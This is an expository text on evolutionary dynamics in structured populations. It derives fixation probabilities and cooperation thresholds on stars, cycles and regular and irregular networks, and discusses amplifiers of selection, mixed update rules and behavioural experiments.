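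Let M_i be the fixation probability with a mutant centre and i mutant leaves, and R_i the same with a resident centre. Write G_i = ir + n − i for the total fitness of the leaves. If the centre is a mutant, the next change is a gained leaf with probability u_i = G_i/(G_i + 1), and otherwise the centre changes type. If the centre is a resident, the next change is a lost leaf with probability v_i = G_i/(G_i + r). Hence

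M_i = u_i M_(i+1) + (1 − u_i) R_i

R_i = v_i R_(i−1) + (1 − v_i) M_i

with R_0 = 0 and M_n = 1. The method of differences still works, but now on the gap between the two centres, M_i − R_i. Rearranging the equations shows that each gap is the previous one multiplied by v_i/u_(i−1). The steps from M_i to M_(i+1) follow from the gaps, and adding them up gives

M_0 = u_0 / (1 + Σ_(j=1..n−1) (1 − u_j) Π_(k=1..j) v_k/u_k)

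Earlier authors had solved the Moran process on the star for constant fitness r under birth-death updating. *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes* (de Souza and Neves, 2020) extends the solution to games and to death-birth updating. For a game, r becomes the relative fitness r_i, which depends on the number of mutants. A mutant on a leaf has R_1 = (1 − v_1) M_0/u_0.

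With constant fitness and death-birth updating, neighbouring factors cancel and the formula shrinks to

M_0 = (nr + 1)/((n + 1)(r + 1))

R_1 = r(nr + 1)/(n(r + 1)(n − 1 + 2r))

One example in de Souza and Neves is a star with 20 leaves and r = 1.2, for which their formulas give the following fixation probabilities.

| First mutant | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 0.541 | 0.017 |
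| On a leaf | 0.032 | 0.294 |
| At a random position | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| In a well-mixed population of 21 | 0.163 | 0.170 |
| Neutral, at a random position | 0.048 | 0.048 |

On a large star, death-birth updating almost cancels the mutant's advantage, while birth-death updating strengthens it. Under death-birth updating, a mutant starting at a random position has a fixation probability of about r/N, so a 10 per cent advantage makes it only 10 per cent more likely to take over than a neutral one. Under birth-death updating, the probability approaches 1 − 1/r² as N grows, as if the mutant's fitness were r².

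On a star, the effect of the centre's type depends on the direction in which types spread. Under death-birth updating, the n leaves together die n times as often as the centre, and each dead leaf is replaced by a copy of the centre. With ten of the 20 leaves mutant, the mutants take over with probability 0.79 if they hold the centre and 0.29 if they don't. Under birth-death updating, a leaf reproduces in almost every step and its offspring replaces the centre, so the centre's type changes constantly. The mutants then take over with probability 0.97 whether or not they hold the centre at the start.

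The other example is a coordination game on a star with ten leaves, with a_CC = 10, a_CD = 5, a_DC = 6 and a_DD = 10. A lone C at a random position takes over with probability 0.068 under death-birth updating and 0.009 under birth-death updating. In a well-mixed population, these probabilities are 0.024 and 0.021 respectively, and the neutral value is 0.091. The star again brings the probability closer to the neutral value under one rule and further from it under the other. In this example everyone plays with the whole population, and the star restricts only who competes with whom. If people play only with their neighbours, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperators on a star, as explained later using random walks.

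As the star grows, the fixation probability under death-birth updating becomes a smooth function of the share of mutant leaves, with a separate curve for each type of centre. Under birth-death updating, it becomes a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, at a share of 5/9 for the coordination game.

### Up to 2^N arrangements

The cycle and the star have enough symmetry to keep the list of states short. On a general network, the product formula doesn't apply, and the first-step method can need one equation for each of the 2^N arrangements. With 100 individuals, that is about 10^30 equations.

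There is probably no general closed formula or fast algorithm for determining which strategy selection favours at arbitrary selection intensity. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that none can exist unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers have made progress by approximating the arrangement of cooperators or by assuming weak selection.

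### Pair approximation

Ohtsuki and colleagues took the first route for networks on which everyone has k neighbours. They tracked p_C, the share of cooperators, and q_(C|C), the probability that a cooperator's neighbour is also a cooperator, which captures clustering. Together these determine the other pair probabilities, such as q_(C|D), the probability that a defector's neighbour is a cooperator. The approximation treats an individual's neighbours as independent of one another once we know that individual's type. This is exact only on an infinite tree, a network without loops.

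Under weak selection, the two numbers change at very different speeds. The share p_C drifts slowly, at a rate proportional to w, because without selection it has no tendency to rise or fall. Clustering changes even when w = 0, since offspring always settle next to their parents. The rate of change of q_(C|C) is proportional to

1 + (k − 1)(q_(C|D) − q_(C|C))

and it settles where this expression is zero, so that

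q_(C|C) − q_(C|D) = 1/(k − 1)

Among any k − 1 of their neighbours, cooperators therefore have on average one more cooperator than defectors do.

Now suppose that a defector dies, and compare a cooperator and a defector who compete for its place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours besides the dead individual. Adding up payoffs, the cooperator has fitness

1 − w + w × ((k − 1) q_(C|C) b − kc)

and the defector has fitness

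1 − w + w × (k − 1) q_(C|D) b

The difference is w(b − kc), because the cooperator has one extra donor and pays k times. If a cooperator dies instead, both competitors also receive a gift from it, and the difference is the same. The cooperator is therefore the stronger competitor if

b/c > k

To turn this advantage into a fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treat p_C as a continuous quantity with a small drift and random noise. For the donation game, their solution simplifies to

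ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w(b − kc)/2

when N is large. With k = 2, this agrees with the exact weak-selection result for a large cycle. The same method gives b/c > k + 2 for imitation updating and no threshold at all for birth-death updating.

Simulations tested the rule at w = 0.01 with N = 100 or 500 on cycles, lattices, random networks with equal or unequal numbers of links, and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many links. For random networks, a new network was drawn for every thousand runs, out of a million in total. Some disagreement with the rule was expected because the derivation assumes a very large network without loops, and real networks have neither property.

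Later work supports the rule but separates these two assumptions. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, note that pair approximation is inexact in general but that exact methods agree with b/c > k. Simulations by Zukewich and colleagues on a square lattice, which has many loops, agreed well with the approximation. For games with more than two players, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, found good agreement on cycles and random regular networks but systematic differences on other networks. These games depend on whole groups of neighbours, so information about pairs may not be enough.

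### Following ancestors backwards

The exact method for weak selection starts from the neutral process. Under neutral death-birth updating, each newcomer is a copy of a randomly chosen neighbour, so the ancestry of the individual at site i, traced back in time, follows a random walk from site to site. Two such walks eventually meet at the position of a common ancestor and move together from then on, so they are called coalescing random walks.

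Let τ_ij be the expected time until walkers from i and j meet, when one of the two, chosen at random, moves at each step. Then τ_ii = 0, and for different sites

τ_ij = 1 + (average of τ over the possible next positions)

This is a set of N(N − 1)/2 linear equations, or 4,950 for N = 100. The times matter because individuals with a recent common ancestor are likely to be the same type. Allen and colleagues show that τ_ij is proportional to the expected time that i and j spend with different types when a single mutant starts at a random position.

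Next, let t_n be the average of τ_ij over the two ends of an n-step walk, where the walk starts at each site with probability proportional to its number of links. Under death-birth updating, two competitors for an empty place are two steps apart. A cooperator must therefore do better than the average individual two steps away. That individual pays the cost less often, to an extent that t_2 measures. Its own neighbours, who might give it gifts, are three steps from the cooperator, whereas the cooperator's neighbours are one step away. The cooperator's advantage in gifts is therefore proportional to t_3 − t_1, and selection favours cooperators if

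b(t_3 − t_1) > c t_2

When t_3 is larger than t_1, this gives the critical ratio

(b/c)* = t_2/(t_3 − t_1)

If payoffs are averages over neighbours, the fixation probability from a random position is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w × (b(t_3 − t_1) − c t_2)/(2N)

On a star, every step of a walk goes from the centre to a leaf or back. A walk with an odd number of steps therefore has one end at the centre and the other at a leaf. All such pairs of sites are equivalent, so t_3 = t_1, and the benefits cancel, leaving only the cost.

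### A path of four individuals

Four individuals in a line, numbered 1 to 4, are a small example that we can solve by hand. By symmetry there are four unknown meeting times. Consider τ_12. If the walker at 1 moves, it lands on 2 and they meet. If the walker at 2 moves, it lands on 1, where they meet, or on 3, each with probability 1/2. So τ_12 = 1 + τ_13/4. The other equations are

τ_23 = 1 + τ_13/2

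τ_13 = 1 + τ_23/2 + τ_12/4 + τ_14/4

τ_14 = 1 + τ_13

Substituting the others into the third gives τ_13 = 32/7. The rest follow: τ_12 = 15/7, τ_23 = 23/7 and τ_14 = 39/7.

A one-step walk is equally likely to use any of the three links, so t_1 = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. Two-step walks either return to their start or end two places away, which they do with probability 1/3, so t_2 = 32/21. Averaging over three-step walks gives t_3 = 61/21. Therefore

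(b/c)* = 32/(61 − 53) = 4

and ρ_C ≈ 1/4 + w(b − 4c)/21. Adding a link between the two ends turns the path into a cycle of four, on which no benefit is enough. Of the six connected networks of four individuals, the path is the only one on which selection can favour cooperators.

### The exact threshold when everyone has k neighbours

For regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, we don't need to solve for the individual meeting times. Let two walkers start at the same site and part. Allen and colleagues prove an identity which implies that, on a regular network, their expected time until they meet again is N when averaged over starting sites. After the first step they are one step apart, so t_1 = N − 1. Lengthening the walk by another step lowers the average by 1, which gives t_2 = N − 2. The next step also lowers it by 1, but two-step walks return to their start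 with probability 1/k, and this adds N/k. So t_3 = N + N/k − 3, and

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

With k = 2, this is the exact threshold for the cycle. In a well-mixed population, where k = N − 1, the threshold is −(N − 1). A negative value means selection can't favour cooperation but can favour spite (paying a cost to harm others).

| Neighbours k | Threshold, N = 100 | Threshold, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
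| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 6.68 | 6.12 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 |

For the donation game under weak selection, the threshold depends only on the population size N and the number of neighbours k. Pair approximation ignores loops, but they do not affect the threshold. The departure from the simple rule b/c > k comes entirely from population size. With ten neighbours in a population of 100, the simple rule gives a threshold that is 18 per cent too low.

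Links can also have different strengths. In their later work, Allen and colleagues show that an "effective degree" captures the network's influence if the network is isothermal, meaning that the total strength of the links is the same at every site.

### Irregular networks

When some individuals have more links than others, no simple count can replace k. Allen and colleagues solved the equations for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. On 71 per cent of them, selection favours cooperators if the benefit is large enough. More links generally made cooperation harder, but networks with the same average number of links had very different thresholds. Thresholds can differ even between two networks of six individuals in which the numbers of links per individual are the same.

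Adding a single link between the centres of two large stars lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2. If the centres of many stars are all linked to one another and each star has many leaves, the threshold approaches 3/2, which is less than the average number of neighbours, 2. Strong ties between pairs help most, because the benefits a cooperator provides then go mainly to someone who is likely to return them. In data on zebras and wild asses, a network that counts every observed association behaves like a well-mixed population, while one that gives more weight to close ties can support cooperation.

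The method is exact only in the limit of weak selection, but simulations on four kinds of network with N = 100 closely matched the predicted thresholds when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent. Measurements in yeast found that a cooperative behaviour reduced fitness by the same amount.

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* extends the calculation to any starting arrangement and to a broad class of update rules. The number of equations grows at most as N^(D+1), so the work grows as a power of N instead of exponentially. Here D is the largest number of individuals whose types combine in a single term of the first-order effect of selection. D is 1 for the donation game, since each gift depends on one giver, and 2 for a general game between two strategies, since a payoff depends on both players.

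### Uncertain payoffs and changing games

Work from 2026 uses the same walks for more complicated games. In *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, cooperators punish defectors with probability p, so a defector's payoff is uncertain. A punished defector loses a fraction B of its payoff if all its neighbours cooperate, and proportionally less if only some do. Punishing adds Qp times c to the cost of cooperating. When someone reconsiders, their attitude to risk affects how they judge a defecting neighbour's payoff. On a large star, with p at most one half, the threshold is

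(b/c)* = 3(1 + Qp)/(Bp(1 − A))

where A is the centre's attitude, from −1 for the most risk-averse to 1 for the most risk-seeking. The leaves' attitudes have no effect, because a leaf has only one neighbour to copy. With p = 0.5, B = 0.2 and free punishment, the threshold is 30 for a risk-neutral centre and 15 for the most risk-averse one. Punishment is what makes the threshold finite, since a risk-neutral centre is enough. Attitudes to risk only move it.

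Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, let the game itself change from step to step. In one case, each pair plays the donation game with probability p_1 and otherwise a snowdrift game, in which a single cooperator secures the benefit b for both players and two cooperators share the cost. Any share of snowdrift games makes the star's threshold finite. In a well-mixed population, it becomes positive if

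p_1 < (2N − 4)/(2N − 1)

so for N = 100, snowdrift games need to make up only 1.5 per cent of the total. Applying the earlier weak-selection inequality for well-mixed populations to the average of the two games gives exactly the same limit. Random switching therefore works here by changing the average payoffs. In a snowdrift game, cooperating with a defector earns b − c, which is more than the zero that two defectors earn, so the added game already rewards a lone cooperator.

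If the players' choices determine the next game, averaging is no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues find that such feedback helps cooperators in the donation game but not always in public goods or snowdrift games. To compare ρ_C with 1/N for a general game, they also need the times at which three walkers meet. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) also derives its threshold from the neutral process, by dividing a coefficient for the cost by a coefficient for the benefit.

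### How far can a network strengthen selection?

An amplifier of selection is a network that gives a mutant with constant fitness r above 1 a higher fixation probability than a well-mixed population does. Amplifiers are common under birth-death updating. The star is one, and some networks bring the fixation probability as close to 1 as we like, even for a tiny advantage. Amplifiers are rare under death-birth updating. Hindersin and Traulsen found that most random networks amplify selection under birth-death updating and suppress it under death-birth updating.

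Tkadlec and colleagues proved why strong amplifiers can't exist under death-birth updating. Suppose that everyone has d neighbours. A lone mutant dies with probability 1/N. One of its neighbours dies with probability d/N, and the mutant wins that place with probability r/(r + d − 1). The first change in the number of mutants is therefore a gain with probability

dr/(dr + d + r − 1)

and the fixation probability can't be higher than this. The same bound holds for any network if d is the average number of neighbours. As d grows it rises towards r/(r + 1), so no network can give a mutant a better chance than r/(r + 1).

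In a large well-mixed population, the fixation probability is 1 − 1/r. For r = 10, this is 0.900 and the upper bound is 0.909, which leaves almost no room for amplification. For r = 1.1, the fixation probability is 0.091 and the bound is 0.524, so the bound is much less informative about small advantages, which are probably the common case.

Any amplification must also disappear as the mutant's fitness r increases. Even a very fit mutant fixes with probability at most 1 − 1/N in a well-mixed population, and this limit is lower wherever individuals have fewer neighbours. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that every network with a missing link gives the mutant a lower fixation probability than the well-mixed population does once r is above 2N², and often at much smaller r.

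The best-known amplifiers under death-birth updating are the Fans, which are stars whose leaves are joined in pairs by strong links. According to Svoboda and colleagues, large Fans amplify selection for r between 1 and 1.618 and raise the fixation probability of nearly neutral mutants by a factor of up to 1.5. The smallest known amplifier whose links are all equally strong has 11 individuals, amplifies selection only for r below about 1.00075 and raises the fixation probability by less than one part in ten million.

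The Fan suppresses selection under birth-death updating, and the star does so under death-birth updating. Svoboda and colleagues looked for a network that amplifies selection under both rules and found several obstacles. A neutral mutant's fixation probability is proportional to its number of links under death-birth updating and to the inverse of that number under birth-death updating, so no starting position gives it a probability above 1/N under both. A mutant's chance of surviving the first change in the number of mutants also can't exceed the value for a well-mixed population under both rules.

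Their solution joins two networks by one very weak link. One part amplifies under birth-death updating and the other, a Fan, under death-birth updating. Because the parts rarely interact, a mutant usually takes over its own part or dies out before the other part has any influence. In an example with 1,001 individuals, 801 of them in the Fan, a mutant with r = 1.05 is 1.44 times as likely to take over as in a well-mixed population under birth-death updating, and 1.14 times as likely under death-birth updating. This network amplifies under both rules for r up to 1.09, and larger networks of the same kind for r up to 1.2.

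### Mixing the rules

Real populations follow no strict order of births and deaths, so it matters whether results survive a mixture. The threshold b/c > 2/p on a large cycle, where p is the share of death-birth steps, is one case of the condition that Zukewich and colleagues derived for the donation game. Pair approximation shows where it comes from. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's lead over its competitor is b − kc. Under birth-death updating the two competitors are neighbours, the cooperator's gift to the defector cancels its extra donor, and the lead is −kc. Weighting the two by p and 1 − p gives

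b/c > k/p

With four neighbours and an even mixture of death-birth and birth-death updating, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost for cooperators to be favoured. A large enough benefit favours cooperators as long as some steps follow death-birth updating. Under pure birth-death updating no benefit is large enough, which suggests that the result against cooperation is less robust than the death-birth result in its favour.

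For constant fitness, an even mixture of birth-death and death-birth updating removes the effect of position. *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* proves that under this mixture a neutral mutant takes over with probability exactly 1/N from any site of any network. If a mutant with d_1 neighbours is linked to a resident with d_2, the mutant replaces the resident with probability 1/(N d_1) under birth-death updating and 1/(N d_2) under death-birth updating. These probabilities swap when the resident replaces the mutant, so the even mixture makes both replacements equally likely.

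A mixture of the two update rules can also give a fixation probability outside the range between the values for each rule alone. On one network of five sites, a neutral mutant at a particular site takes over with probability 0.167 under death-birth updating, 0.194 under birth-death updating and 0.200 under an even mixture.

The 2025 paper also examines when simulation can estimate fixation probabilities efficiently. This works if a single run isn't too long and fixation isn't too rare. For an even mixture and r of at least 1, the expected length of a run is at most of order N⁴ steps, and the fixation probability is at least 1/N. The number of runs needed for any chosen percentage accuracy with high probability therefore grows no faster than a power of N. Similar results were already known for each pure rule. For other mixtures, the paper proves such results for networks on which individuals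 have at most two different numbers of neighbours, and for most sufficiently dense random networks if r is above 1. The general case is open. With r below 1, fixation can be too rare to observe in any reasonable number of simulations.

### Experiments with people

*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* cites experiments supporting the idea that networks promote cooperation, but other experiments give it less support. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed an experiment in which 400 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on square lattices. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while in ten others the neighbours changed after each interaction. Cooperation was substantially lower than theoretical models had predicted.

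That is weak evidence against b/c > k, partly because the groups were small. If the 400 people were divided equally among the 25 groups, each group had 16. On a lattice with no boundary and four neighbours per person, the exact threshold for N = 16 is 14/(4 − 2) = 7, not 4. The rule also assumes that people copy their neighbours as in death-birth updating, without regard to their own success.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested the older idea that cooperation does better when a person's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. They placed groups of 24 people on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to a random regular network, and found that the arrangement had no significant effect on average contributions. The rule b/c > k does not predict that cooperation does better on such networks, because in the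 donation game under weak selection, rearranging the links of a connected network leaves the threshold unchanged if everyone keeps the same number of neighbours.
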